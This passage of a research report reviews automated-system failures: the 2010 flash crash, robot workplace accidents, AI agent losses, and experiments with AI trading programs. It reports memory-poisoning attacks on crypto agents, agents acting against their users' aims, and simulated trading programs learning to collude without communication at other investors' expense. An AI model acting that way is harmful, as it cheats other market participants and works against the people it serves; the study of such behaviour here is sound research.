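A program that sets its selling pace by volume can sell faster when fast traders are only passing the same contracts back and forth. In that case, high volume does not mean, as it normally does, that many investors are present and that a large sale will have little effect on the price. At nine percent of a volume of 55,000 contracts, the program would sell about 5,000, or 25 times what the high-frequency traders were willing to add to their holdings.

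At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange, CME, automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds under a type of circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading when prices move too far. Buyers then returned, and the futures were back at their earlier level by 2:55. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* describes firms switching their trading systems back on as they began to see the low prices as an opportunity.

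Individual shares took longer to settle. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 at 2:50. Dealers at the time could meet their duty to quote a price by leaving a placeholder bid of a penny, and when the real buyers withdrew, only the placeholders remained. Accenture's price collapsed after the futures had started to recover. The pause in Chicago did not apply to the stock exchanges, where the second half of the crash took place.

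#### The dispute over the cause

CME denied that the fund's order was responsible. It argued that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume, that the fund made less than 5% of the sales in the three and a half minutes before the low, and that it sold more than half its contracts while prices were rising again. CME also considered the order too ordinary to explain such a rare event. According to Nautilus, firms like Waddell & Reed may make dozens or even hundreds of similar trades a year without trouble.

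The second argument is stronger than the first. A seller's share of volume is a poor measure of its pressure on the price when much of the volume is traders passing contracts to each other. In such a market, a steady seller can matter a great deal even with 5% of the sales. But if hundreds of similar orders did no harm, the order can't be a sufficient cause, and the state of the market that afternoon must also have mattered. The official account includes this point, so the disagreement is partly about how much weight to give each factor.

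In 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader based in London, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", or placing large orders he did not intend to trade in order to move the price. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tested this with a record of every order in the E-mini market, timed to the millisecond. Sell orders did build up in the hour before the crash, as the accusation would predict, but only at prices far from those of actual trades. On other days, similar imbalances had almost no relation to later price movements. Aldrich and colleagues therefore think it very unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and find the official explanation consistent with the data. They cannot rule out that some firm's algorithm was reacting to those distant orders, because no outsider has seen the algorithms.

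They also compared the day with 9 August 2011, when the exchange handled a record number of messages. The market was under similar stress, and the futures followed a similar path during the same hour of the afternoon, but without the sudden plunge and rebound. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that stress and heavy traffic are not enough to cause such a plunge.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2011), in *The Flash Crash*, used records of individual transactions from 6 May and the three previous days, and found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. If so, their programs were operating roughly as usual rather than malfunctioning, although their usual trading no longer helped in that day's market.

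Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019) links the crash to a breakdown in price alignment between markets. US investors can trade the same share on many exchanges, and arbitrageurs normally keep the prices aligned. According to an INSEAD Knowledge article about the research, this alignment broke down just before the crash, and the stocks in which it broke down first were also the first to crash. A seller then had to rely on the buyers on one exchange. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive, and the order of events alone does not rule out that a third factor disturbed both the alignment and the prices.

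The reason for the recovery is also uncertain. The official report attributes it to CME's five-second pause. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of trades in the S&P 500 tracking fund had been arriving later and later since the crash began, so traders were seeing old prices without knowing it. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to label the trades as late, and prices started to recover almost immediately. Traders may have withdrawn because they did not trust the data, then returned when the labels showed why prices looked wrong. The delays may also have been just a symptom of heavy trading, and Aldrich and colleagues describe their idea as preliminary. Because the pause and the labelling happened so close together, the crash is weaker evidence for circuit breakers than it first appears.

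None of these explanations requires that any program malfunctioned. The 2010 case is therefore the most relevant of the three for firms that test their models one at a time. Waddell & Reed could have tested its selling program on hundreds of ordinary days and found nothing wrong, because the danger depended on how other firms' programs would respond. Testing a learned model would also fail to reveal this kind of danger if the test data came from calm markets or treated other traders' behaviour as fixed.

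### Outages at shared suppliers

An error can also reach many firms that do not trade with each other. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), published in November, cites recent outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft as examples of how trouble at one provider can affect many firms at once. It does not list the firms or their losses, so the examples show that problems can spread this way but not how much damage they caused.

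A cloud outage normally stops decisions instead of corrupting them. A dealer that loses its pricing model may have to stop quoting, which is safe for the dealer. But if ten dealers rent computing power from the same provider and all stop together, investors who need to sell would find few buyers, much as they did in the 2010 flash crash, although the cause would lie outside the market.

A faulty update to a shared AI model could be harder to notice because the model would keep producing plausible numbers. Firms might not discover the fault by comparing results with competitors, who might be using the same model. The outages at Google and Microsoft offer little guidance here because everyone affected by an outage can tell that the service has stopped.

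Regulators do not yet know the full extent of these dependencies. UK firms will have to report their important suppliers under common rules from March 2027, which should help the authorities find providers that many firms rely on. The Bank of England's committee also noted that flaws in widely used open-source software could affect several firms and market operators at once, even if the firms had chosen different suppliers.

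### Losses involving AI agents

Investigators could explain the Knight and Citigroup failures because both firms had detailed logs and employees who could describe what they had been trying to do. A loss may be harder to explain when a large language model agent sends the order or payment. The agent might have chosen the wrong action despite having correct instructions and data (model error). An outsider might have fed it false information, as in the attacks on crypto agents' stored memory that the AFM described. Or the owner might have given it the wrong settings or far more authority than it needed.

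A model error, an attack or an owner's mistake can each produce the same transfer, but they need different remedies. More testing on ordinary tasks may reduce model error but would do little against a determined attacker. A spending limit would help in all three cases, unless the owner's mistake was setting it too high.

The Bank of England's committee wrote in November that recent incidents had shown a growing risk of agents acting against the aims of their developers and users. It did not name any financial firm that had lost money this way. The committee wants records that identify which agent acted, for whom and with what permissions.

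An investigator could identify excessive permissions fairly quickly from such records. To separate model error from manipulation, the investigator would also need to know everything the agent had read before it acted, including web pages that may since have changed. Even the Citigroup error would look ambiguous if an agent had made it. Entering 58 million in the wrong box and then accepting a display of minus 58 million would be a model error, but Citigroup's own software had put a false price on the screen.

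### What the public record leaves out

These cases cannot show how often automated trading fails. Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the number of occasions on which a failure could have happened, and firms publish neither. Citigroup's New York desk may have stopped several mistyped baskets in the nine years that it had a hard limit, or none. Regulators have little reason to write about a basket that was stopped before it reached the market, because it lost no money.

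Smaller losses are also easy to miss. In October 2011, Knight accidentally used test data to quote prices in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. In May 2018, Citigroup lost $2.7 million when it bought 2 million shares for a client at the close of trading without making the matching sale. Regulators describe both incidents as background to the later, much larger failures. Other firms may have had similar losses that went unreported because no larger failure followed.

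Knight's response to the 2011 loss, ten months before the router failed, shows that a firm may learn little even from its own near miss. According to the SEC, Knight changed the system that had used the test data but did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

The selection also favours sudden, large failures. A learned model that misprices bonds slightly every day might cost a dealer more over a year than a single large error would, but the loss would be spread over thousands of trades and mixed with ordinary market movements. There might be no incident to investigate, and the dealer might never discover that the model was at fault.

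## Accident records from robots and automated plants

Records of robot accidents are probably more complete than those of trading failures, because an employer can hardly miss an injury such as a crushed hand, and insurers, hospitals and government agencies all record injuries at work. A dealer may never notice that a model misprices its bonds. The accident records are still a poor guide to AI, because they usually describe what struck the worker and seldom what kind of software controlled it.

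### How many deaths and injuries

Two published counts of robot-related deaths in the US differ. NIOSH (2017), the federal research institute for workplace safety, reported 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015 in a press release. Layne (2023) counted 41 in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, although that study covers two more years and Layne also works at NIOSH. Both counts come from the same national census of deaths at work, according to ISHN's *NIOSH announces new robotics research center* (2017), so different sources do not explain the gap.

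At least 20 of the institute's 61 deaths are missing from Layne's 41, probably because the two counts used different methods. The census had no separate code for robots, so Layne searched its written descriptions for words like "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each match and kept only the deaths that had involved a robot. This excluded, for example, workers who ran robots as part of their job but died from unrelated causes. The press release doesn't describe the institute's method. Its count may include such cases, or the institute may have used a wider definition of a robot.

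A review of this kind can remove a large share of keyword matches. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) found 2,399 possible robot injuries by searching insurance claims for keywords, but confirmed only 1,076 after reading the descriptions. The figure of 41 deaths is therefore better supported than 61, and NIOSH now cites it on its overview page, *Robotics in the Workplace*. The figure may still be too low, because Layne did not search for "manipulator" or "autonomous mobile robot", and some descriptions, especially before 2011, were very short.

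For nonfatal injuries, *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 accidents in the severe injury reports that employers send to OSHA. These reports cover amputations, the loss of an eye and hospital stays, but only in 32 of 54 US states and territories (*Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*). They leave out Michigan, which has many car factories. The Ohio claims include much milder injuries, and 85% of them led to no more than a week off work. However, Ohio's state insurer does not cover most very large employers, which often use many robots.

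South Korea has the most detailed national figures. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, combined government statistics with accident investigations and found 369 accidents that injured workers.

| Study | Period | Cases | Fixed robots | Mobile robots | Maintenance or setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | 1992–2017 | 41 US deaths | 83% | 17% | at least 59% |
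| Sanders and colleagues | 2015–2022 | 77 severe US accidents | 70% | 30% | not given |
| Suresh and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 1,076 Ohio claims | 87% | 6% | not given |
| Lee and colleagues | 2009–2019 | 369 South Korean accidents | not given | not given | 54% |

None of the studies gives a rate per robot or per hour worked. Deaths in the US stayed at seven to nine in each period of five or six years, while yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. Ohio's claims fell by about half over the 20 years. Both trends suggest the average robot has become safer. Suresh and colleagues think newer safety standards may be part of the reason, but without reliable employee counts they could not rule out that fewer people were working near the robots.

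Many of the Ohio injuries also had little to do with how a robot moved. About 21% were strains, for example from lifting robot parts, and 11% were falls, slips or trips. The robot had no power in at least 19% of all claims.

### Work inside the fence

In normal production, a fence or light curtain keeps people away from a robot arm. The danger is greatest when someone has to enter the guarded area. OSHA warns that during programming, testing or adjustment, a worker may be within reach of the arm, where any unintended movement can injure them.

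Of the 41 US deaths, 24 happened during maintenance. The descriptions name the task in 17 of these cases, and in 12 of those the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. The 59% in the table is a minimum, because a short description may not mention the task. From 2005 onwards, when descriptions were generally fuller, the share was 73%.

In South Korea, 43% of robot accidents happened during maintenance and 11% during installation or preparation. The other 46% happened while the robot was in operation, but Lee and colleagues describe the work in these cases as abnormal too, such as pulling out a foreign object without properly stopping the robot. If that is true of nearly all of these cases, few of the accidents involved a worker doing an ordinary task beside a normally running robot.

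Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the accidents to unsafe behaviour and 132 to unsafe conditions. In 148 of the 237, the behaviour was entering a dangerous place, which they link to haste, heavy workloads and tight deadlines. A worker can walk up to a moving arm only if the guard is missing, open or easy to get around, so another investigator could have attributed many of the same accidents to inadequate guarding, an unsafe condition.

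A learned model could add to these accidents without appearing to cause any of them. Suppose a new picking model makes robot arms drop one more package in every thousand. Amazon's Robin arms have handled 6 million packages a day, and at that volume 6,000 more packages would be dropped daily. The robots or the conveyors might deal with most of them, but people would have to clear some by hand. If an arm then hit one of those people, the accident report would probably describe a maintenance task and an open gate without mentioning the model's poor choice of grip.

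### Arms, vehicles and shared workspaces

Fixed arms account for most cases in all three US studies, as expected of machines that have been common in factories for decades. Mobile robots make up a larger share of the severe injuries than of the deaths, possibly because the severe injury reports are more recent and so include more of the vehicles that warehouses have bought in the past decade. According to Sanders and colleagues, fixed robots mostly amputated fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mostly broke legs and feet.

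The Ohio study classifies 76% of its claims as "collaborative", a term Suresh and colleagues use for any case in which a person and a robot shared a task or a workspace, including loading parts and welding. A large conventional arm can therefore count as collaborative if someone was feeding it parts, although the term usually refers to cobots, arms that manufacturers design to work in close contact with people. The figure shows that most of the injured people were working with the robot rather than passing by, but it does not show whether cobots are more dangerous than other arms.

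In 55% of cases, the reviewers could not tell from the claims whether the robot had a cage. In the rest, uncaged robots outnumbered caged ones by more than two to one.

### The deaths of 1979, 1981 and 1984

The first known robot death in the US happened in January 1979 at a Ford factory in Michigan, where one-ton transfer vehicles fetched parts from tall storage racks. Robert Williams, aged 25, climbed to the third level of a rack while the vehicles were still running, and the arm of one struck him from behind. Accounts differ on why he was there. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) reports that a fault in the inventory system meant Williams had to fetch parts by hand. In a Michigan appeals court opinion, Sullivan wrote that Williams went in to investigate a malfunction. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* mentions that the factory considered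 the robot too slow. In each version, Williams went in because the automation was not working well enough.

The robot kept working, and nobody found Williams for half an hour. His family sued the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, alleging that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. A jury ordered the company to pay $10 million. If the family was right, the robot could not detect a person in its path, and nothing outside its program would have stopped it.

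A safeguard did exist in the next two cases. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, climbed over a safety fence to repair a robot. Unhooking the fence would have cut the robot's power. Posch writes that Urada accidentally set the arm moving while it was in manual mode, and that colleagues could not help because they did not know how to switch the robot off.

In 1984 a 34-year-old operator at a US die-casting plant crossed a safety rail to clean up scrap metal. The operator did not use the gate, which had an interlock that stopped the robot when the gate opened. The back of the robot crushed the operator against a fixed pole. The operator had taken a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier. CDC (1985), the US public health agency, judged that the rail was probably less effective against deliberate entry than accidental entry. It also found that neither the operator nor the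 other workers seemed to have recognised the danger of the pole.

None of these three deaths required a wrong decision by the robot. The interlocks in the 1981 and 1984 cases were independent limits, but they protected only people who entered through the proper opening. A learned controller behind the same fence would have been no safer unless it could recognise a person and stop.

### Five kinds of physical failure

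*Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* sorts 303 accident reports into seven types, including unexpected activation, faulty commands, and sensor and signal errors. Grouping accidents by the part of the system that failed helps in judging what AI adds. The failure may be in the guard, the restart, the robot's perception, the coordination of a fleet, or a software update. One accident can belong to several groups.

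Missing or defeated guarding accounts for the three early deaths, if the Williams family's allegation is correct. A guard may also fail to keep a robot in. *Robot Makers Sued After Robot Kills Michigan Worker* (Khoury) reports that a robot struck and killed Wanda Holbrook while she was inspecting a faulty section of machinery. Her widower's lawsuit alleges that the robot should not have been able to reach her area and that its doing so proves a design defect. These claims are not findings, but if they are right, the people who guarded the cell considered workers entering it without doing enough to keep the robot inside.

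Unexpected restarts happen when a machine that looks switched off is only paused. Layne describes a laser-guided forklift that reactivated and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it. A driverless vehicle that has stopped for an obstacle may be programmed to continue once the obstacle is gone, so the person who clears its path can set it moving. Locking the power off before clearing the obstacle prevents this, whatever software controls the vehicle.

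In cases of wrong perception, the robot acts on incorrect information about its surroundings. In 2023, a robot in South Korea reportedly mistook a worker for a box and killed him. A learned vision model that mislabeled the worker could explain this, but so could a much simpler device. A basic light sensor registers only that something has blocked its beam, whether a box or a person. In an older US case described in Layne, someone accidentally tripped a light sensor, and a robotic platform then struck and killed a worker. Before counting the South Korean death as an AI error, an investigator would need to know which kind of sensing the robot used and why a person could be within its reach while it had power.

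Fleet coordination can fail even if every vehicle works correctly. If a central system assigns two driverless mine trucks the same stretch of road, they may collide while following their instructions exactly. In 2021, robots collided in a warehouse run by Ocado, a British online grocer, and a fire followed. The collision alone does not prove that the coordinating software was at fault, since a broken wheel or a failed brake can also put a robot in the wrong place. The fire shows that a small collision between machines can have large consequences even when no one is nearby.

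The last group, faulty updates, is the hardest to find in injury records. An update might make an arm restart sooner after a jam, or pass closer to where a technician usually stands, while the technician still relies on experience of the old behaviour. Knight Capital's staff made a similar mistake when they assumed that removing new code would return their router to a safe state. None of these studies traces a death or injury to an update, but their records contain so little about software that they could easily include such a case.

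### Why the records rarely mention a learned model

Few of these accidents probably involved AI decisions. Layne found that most of the deaths appeared to involve traditional industrial robots, which usually repeat a recorded path. All four studies also end by 2022, before companies began trying out vision-language-action models on factory floors. The studies describe the danger of heavy, fast machines under mostly conventional control, so a low number of AI accidents in those years is weak evidence about the learned controllers that firms are installing now.

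The records also lack detail. An Ohio claim describes the accident in one to three sentences. In one claim, an employee reached under an automated guided vehicle for a safety switch, and the wheel ran over the employee's hand. The reviewers could tell from this that the robot was mobile and had power, but not whether it followed a magnetic strip or a learned map. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* acknowledges that injury data systems lack detailed information on how robot accidents happened.

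Short summaries can even lose basic facts. Claims Journal (2019) describes a worker who died in 2001 after putting his head beneath a robot to look into an injection moulding machine. Layne describes what appears to be the same death, but says the worker was on top of the robot, looking for tools. Official knowledge has been incomplete from the start. In 1985, six years after Williams was killed, CDC called the die-casting death the first documented robot death in the US.

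Newer records will be somewhat better because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) revised its injury codes for data from 2023 onwards. The codes now distinguish injuries during normal machine operation from those during maintenance or malfunction, and they include a new code for "autonomous or robotic system failure". The new code may still group a broken cable with a vision model's error. It might not cover the 1979 death, because a robot that carries out its program as intended has not obviously failed.

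Suresh and colleagues suggest that injury reports include the robot's model number. That would help investigators find mechanical defects, but arms with the same model number can run different software, and an arm's software can change from month to month. To identify an AI decision, an investigator would need the version of the learned model, the sensor data from the seconds before the accident, and the commands the model sent to the arm.

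Process plants hardly appear in these studies because the researchers searched for keywords related to robots. If a learned model set a temperature too high and a vessel burst, the record would probably describe a burn or an explosion and contain none of those keywords.

### Local injuries and shared faults

A robot arm bolted to the floor can reach only a few metres, and in each of the fatal cases above the robot killed one person. An accident with one robot also does not change how other robots of the same model move. Knight's faulty router, by contrast, moved prices for people who had never dealt with the firm.

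The cause of the accident may nevertheless be present at both sites. If a manufacturer sells the same badly guarded cell to fifty factories, the hazard exists in all fifty from the first day, although the accidents may happen years apart. A software update can introduce a hazard at many sites overnight, and a faulty batch of sensors can affect even robots with different controllers.

Current records make such common causes hard to find. The national death census removes brand names and other proprietary information from its descriptions, so two deaths involving the same product would look unrelated to a researcher. The manufacturer may be the only party able to connect them, and it might learn of an accident late or only through a lawsuit. Financial regulators, by contrast, could see from trading data that Knight was the source of the disturbance.

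A fault can also harm people outside the plant through its products. If a learned model sets the wrong temperature in a food plant, nobody on site may be hurt, but the spoiled batch can reach hundreds of shops before a laboratory test reveals the problem. The workplace records would contain no injury, and the people who became ill would appear in public health statistics with no mention of the plant's software.

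## Experiments with AI traders in simulated and live markets

Past failures offer little evidence about trading programs that firms have only begun to use. Experiments can provide some of the missing evidence. A researcher can run many copies of a program in an artificial market, change one condition at a time, and see every decision and the information it was based on. Most of the recent experiments examine how AI traders affect one another.

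### A run on a simulated fund

In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper from May 2026, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated a run on a mutual fund, in which investors rush to withdraw their money because they expect others to do the same. Fifty investors each hold one share. Twenty never leave. The other 30 are AI programs, and each must decide, without consulting the others, whether to redeem its share now or keep it until the fund's investments mature.

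Redeeming pays 1. The payoff from staying depends on the strength of the fund's investments, a number θ between 0 and 1, and on how many others leave. The fund has to sell assets in a hurry and at a discount, so it gives up assets worth 1.25 for every 1 it pays out, and the investors who stay bear the cost. If W investors redeem, each one who stays receives:

(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W) × 2θ

At θ = 0.6, for example, staying pays 1.2 if no other program redeems, exactly 1 if 20 do, and about 0.79 if all 29 do.

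An investor does better to redeem when θ is below 0.5 and to stay when it is above about 0.77, whatever the others do. Between these values, the best choice is to do what the others do, so in theory there are two stable outcomes, in which either all 30 investors stay or all 30 redeem. A run in this range is needless because every investor would have earned more if they had all stayed.

Another version of the experiment included default risk. The fund succeeds with probability θ and earns a return of 2, and if it fails, investors who stayed get nothing. The average payoff is the same as before, so an investor who cares only about averages should choose the same way in both versions.

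Anand and colleagues compared two kinds of AI investor. Q-learning is a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a running estimate of the payoff from each action in each situation. The program usually takes the action with the higher estimate but sometimes picks at random, less often as training goes on. After each episode, it updates the estimate for the chosen action to nine-tenths of the old estimate plus one-tenth of the latest payoff. Each program trained for 500,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated the training 25 times.

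The other investors were copies of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each copy received the rules of the game in a separate request and decided once, with no practice. The researchers repeated this three times.

Without default risk, the Q-learning programs and the language models both behaved as theory predicts outside the middle range. Within that range, the Q-learning programs all switched from redeeming to staying at about θ = 0.56, the same point at which an investor would switch if they expected the others to toss a coin, while some copies of the language models redeemed and others stayed.

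Adding default risk hardly changed the language models' decisions, but the Q-learning programs now kept redeeming at strengths up to about θ = 0.85. At that level, staying pays 1.7 on average if everyone stays and about 1.11 if all the other programs leave, yet the programs redeemed for a guaranteed payoff of 1.

### The hot stove effect

Anand and colleagues attribute the excessive redemptions to the hot stove effect, in which a learner that stops choosing an option after bad luck also stops collecting the evidence that would correct its estimate of that option. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either.

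In a simplified example that ignores other investors, a fund succeeds 80% of the time. Staying invested pays 2 if the fund succeeds and nothing if it defaults, an average of 1.6, while redeeming pays 1. A Q-learning program has correctly estimated the value of staying at 1.6, but each default multiplies that estimate by 0.9. Five defaults in a row lower it to 1.44, 1.30, 1.17, 1.05 and finally 0.94. The program now rates staying below redeeming, so it switches. Because it updates only the estimate for the action it takes, its estimate for staying remains at 0.94. Five successes in a row would have done no lasting harm, because the program would have kept staying and later defaults would have brought the estimate back down.

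Five defaults in a row have a probability of 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,100. But if the 25 values of θ come up equally often, each appears in 20,000 of the 500,000 episodes, which is enough for several such streaks. Early in training, a random choice soon leads the program back to staying, but by the end it picks at random in fewer than one episode in a hundred. The programs also tend to switch together, because one default hits every investor who stayed.

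Several further tests support this explanation. When a failed fund repaid 0.75 instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, the switching point fell by about 0.2, and the programs no longer redeemed where staying was always better. Letting the fund run out of cash made redeeming risky too, but did not balance the two options. The programs then redeemed up to about θ = 0.95, because a run was certain to leave those who stayed with nothing, while those who redeemed might be early enough in the queue to be paid.

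The simulations also varied how much weight the programs gave to the latest payoff. At θ = 0.8, the programs first learned to stay and then drifted back to redeeming. Those that gave recent payoffs more weight drifted back sooner, while the slowest learners were still staying when the simulation ended. A firm that had tested one of the faster learners halfway through would have seen correct behaviour and had no warning of the reversal.

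The effect depends on random choices becoming rare. A program that kept trying both actions would continue to correct its estimates, but Anand and colleagues consider this unrealistic because experiments cost money, and a fund manager would find it hard to justify random bets with clients' savings. A firm could instead train its model on past data that includes the results of staying, whatever the model would have chosen. The experiment's warning therefore applies only to programs that learn solely from their own trades.

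### Why identical language models disagreed

The language models had no past losses to overreact to. Their written reasoning shows that they did well at working out the average payoff from the rules in the prompt. An investor deciding whether to stay needs to know how many others would have to redeem before staying became the worse choice. At θ = 0.6, the models got the correct number, 20. At θ = 0.55, the correct number is 13.3, and their average was 13.6.

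This calculation does not show how many others will redeem. At θ = 0.55, some copies of the model stayed because they reasoned that everyone would settle on the outcome that was best for the group. Others redeemed because they assumed that everyone would play safe, gave both actions equal odds, or prepared for the worst case. All the copies had the same prompt, and the researchers had set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero. Tiny numerical differences between requests were apparently enough to change the reasoning.

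The wording of the prompt also mattered. When the researchers replaced all mention of funds and investors with "Action A" and "Action B", fewer copies redeemed. They suspect that financial language triggers a caution the model learned in training. If so, a firm that validated a model with one prompt could not assume the results would hold for a reworded version.

Anand and colleagues also gave each investor its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ. All the language models then reasoned in terms of a cutoff, redeeming if their reading fell below a certain value and staying otherwise. In the working paper's example, at θ = 0.55, 16 copies redeemed and 14 stayed, because some readings fell below the cutoff and others above it. The copies' shared rule made the group easier to predict, but they did not all act alike. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik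 and colleagues, 2026), a short summary for general readers, nevertheless presents such private information as a remedy that leads the models to take the same action. The Q-learning programs redeemed more when the readings were less accurate, though the differences between readings also kept them from all redeeming at once.

The evidence on language models comes from three repetitions with a single model. That model received the exact payoff formula, which real investors rarely have. A prompt that described the scenario in ordinary language, without the formula, gave much the same results, so the model did not need the formula to recognise the problem.

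### Collusion without communication

The learning programs in the fund game hurt themselves, but such programs can also coordinate and profit at other investors' expense. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which two Q-learning programs are given an asset's value and trade with investors who don't know it.

The programs profit by buying when the price is too low, but their buying raises the price. Suppose the asset is underpriced by 12 and each unit the two programs buy raises the price by 1. If each buys 4 units, the price rises by 8, and each earns 4 per unit, or 16 in all. If each buys only 3, the price rises by 6 and each earns 18. But either program could then raise its own profit to 20 by buying 4, which would reduce the other's to 15. Competition should therefore push both to buy 4.

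Dou and colleagues say the programs collude when they earn more than they would under competition, even though each could gain in the short term by trading more at the other's expense. Their collusion index is 0 for full competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 independent sessions, and each session ran at least until the programs' strategies had stayed the same for a million periods.

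With little random trading in the market, the index averaged about 0.75, and the programs earned about 10% more than under competition. That is a large part of the possible gain, since even a perfect cartel earns only 12.5% more in the example with round numbers.

The programs could not see each other's orders, but they could see the last price and what the asset had turned out to be worth. An unusually large price movement was a sign that someone had traded heavily. The programs learned to trade cautiously after a moderate movement and aggressively after a large one, which in effect punished cheating. When the researchers forced one program to trade more for a single period, it gained at first, but in the next period both programs traded aggressively and lost. When the researchers removed the last price from the information the programs received, the index fell to zero, which is the best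 evidence that the punishment sustained the collusion.

When a market has a lot of random trading, or few investors who trade without regard to news about the asset, prices reveal too little for this form of collusion to work. The programs colluded in these markets too, but through a learning error similar to the hot stove effect. A large order loses heavily if random traders push the price in the same direction. After such a loss, a program avoids large orders and never learns that they are very profitable on average. After a lucky gain, it repeats the order until its estimate of the order's profit falls to a realistic level. Both programs therefore end up trading too little, and each benefits from the other's restraint. When the researchers made one of them cheat in this setting, the other did not react.

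The same bias had opposite effects on the programs' earnings in the two studies. In the fund game, an overcautious investor redeems and imposes a cost on those who stay, while an overcautious speculator leaves the price at a level its rival can profit from.

The collusion cost other investors money. With little random trading, each program earned about 54 in the model's units, and the investors who ignored the news lost about 108. Prices also reflected the asset's value less accurately. Collusion generally weakened as the number of speculators rose to nine, so the danger is probably greatest in markets with only a few well-informed firms.

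#### Objections to the collusion result

The Bloomberg column *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025) objected to the word "collusion". Brown argued that to collude is to make a secret agreement, and the researchers say that their programs had no agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues define collusion by conduct and accept that their definition differs from the legal one. They also acknowledge that some economists would not apply the term to the learning error, since it involves no punishment. The term used does not change how much a pension fund loses from a worse price. But the absence of any evidence of communication or shared intent makes prosecution harder, because competition law usually relies on such evidence.

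The programs' long training time is a more serious difficulty. They took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to reach stable behavior in the experiments, and no firm would let a program learn in live trading for that long. Dou and colleagues reply that firms usually train such programs in simulated markets. This answers only part of the objection, because rival firms would each use their own simulator, so their programs would not have trained against each other.

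Slow learning looks like a temporary obstacle to collusion, because newer algorithms may learn faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) found that programs that set the prices of goods could reach collusion within 50,000 periods. In 36% of the simulations, the programs had learned punishments that made cheating for one period unprofitable. Collusion may well take longer in financial markets, because traders cannot see their rivals' orders the way shops can see their rivals' prices.

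A firm would have trouble detecting this collusion in its own tests because a colluding program would stand out mainly for its good profits. A cap on order size would not help either, since the program colludes by trading less.

### Do language models follow the crowd?

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models herd. They counted a trader as herding only if it ignored its own information to follow earlier trades, a stricter definition than usual. They repeated a 2009 experiment on 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the people with four language models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B, and Amazon's Nova Pro.

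In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, which is right 70% of the time. Traders act one after another, and everyone sees the earlier trades. After each trade, the price moves to reflect the information in that trade. The experiment had four sessions, each with eight traders and eight trading periods.

In the basic version, following one's own signal is always the better choice. The models did this fully in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In another version, the price adjusts more slowly, so joining the crowd is sometimes better. The models followed their own signals 97% of the time in that version, and the professionals 51%. The models did not herd in either version. In about 9% of their decisions in the basic version, they traded against the crowd regardless of their signal.

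These results overstate how sensible the models' trading was, because the models often ignored information already reflected in the price. In one session, the price had dropped to 15.52 after a series of sales. A model with a bad signal still bought, calculating that a 30% chance of being worth 100 made the asset worth 30. But the earlier sales had already cut that chance to about 16%. Combining this with the bad signal gives a value of about 7, so the model should have sold.

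The models also herded when Hansen and Lee told them that herding was optimal. In the version with slower prices, they then herded in 47% of decisions, and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A firm that adjusts a model to make more money could therefore bring back the herding that the original model lacked.

Colours caused a different kind of failure. When green meant good news and red meant bad, the results hardly changed. When the researchers reversed these meanings, the models traded in the opposite direction to their signals in about a quarter of decisions. Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, although the prompt explained the colours, while the more advanced Claude 3.7 was unaffected. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may not make this mistake. It still shows why validation has to include inputs that conflict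 with the associations a model has learned, such as an indicator whose sign the data supplier has reversed.

The largest gap in the experiment is that every trader had its own signal. If ten funds give the same news report to the same model, they share a signal and may all sell at once without copying one another. Hansen and Lee leave this danger for other research. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a literature review, explains that a well-designed market can reach sensible prices even if individual traders are naive, but only if their errors are independent, and that traders running the same model may all make the same error.

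### Language models on a simulated exchange

The models in the Federal Reserve experiment could only buy one unit, sell one unit or do nothing. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, gave models a market more like a stock exchange. Traders can place several orders at once, choose quantities, and set the worst price they will accept. Unfilled orders stay in an order book from one round to the next, and the shares pay dividends. Since language models are too slow for continuous trading, the exchange works in rounds and processes each round's orders in random sequence.

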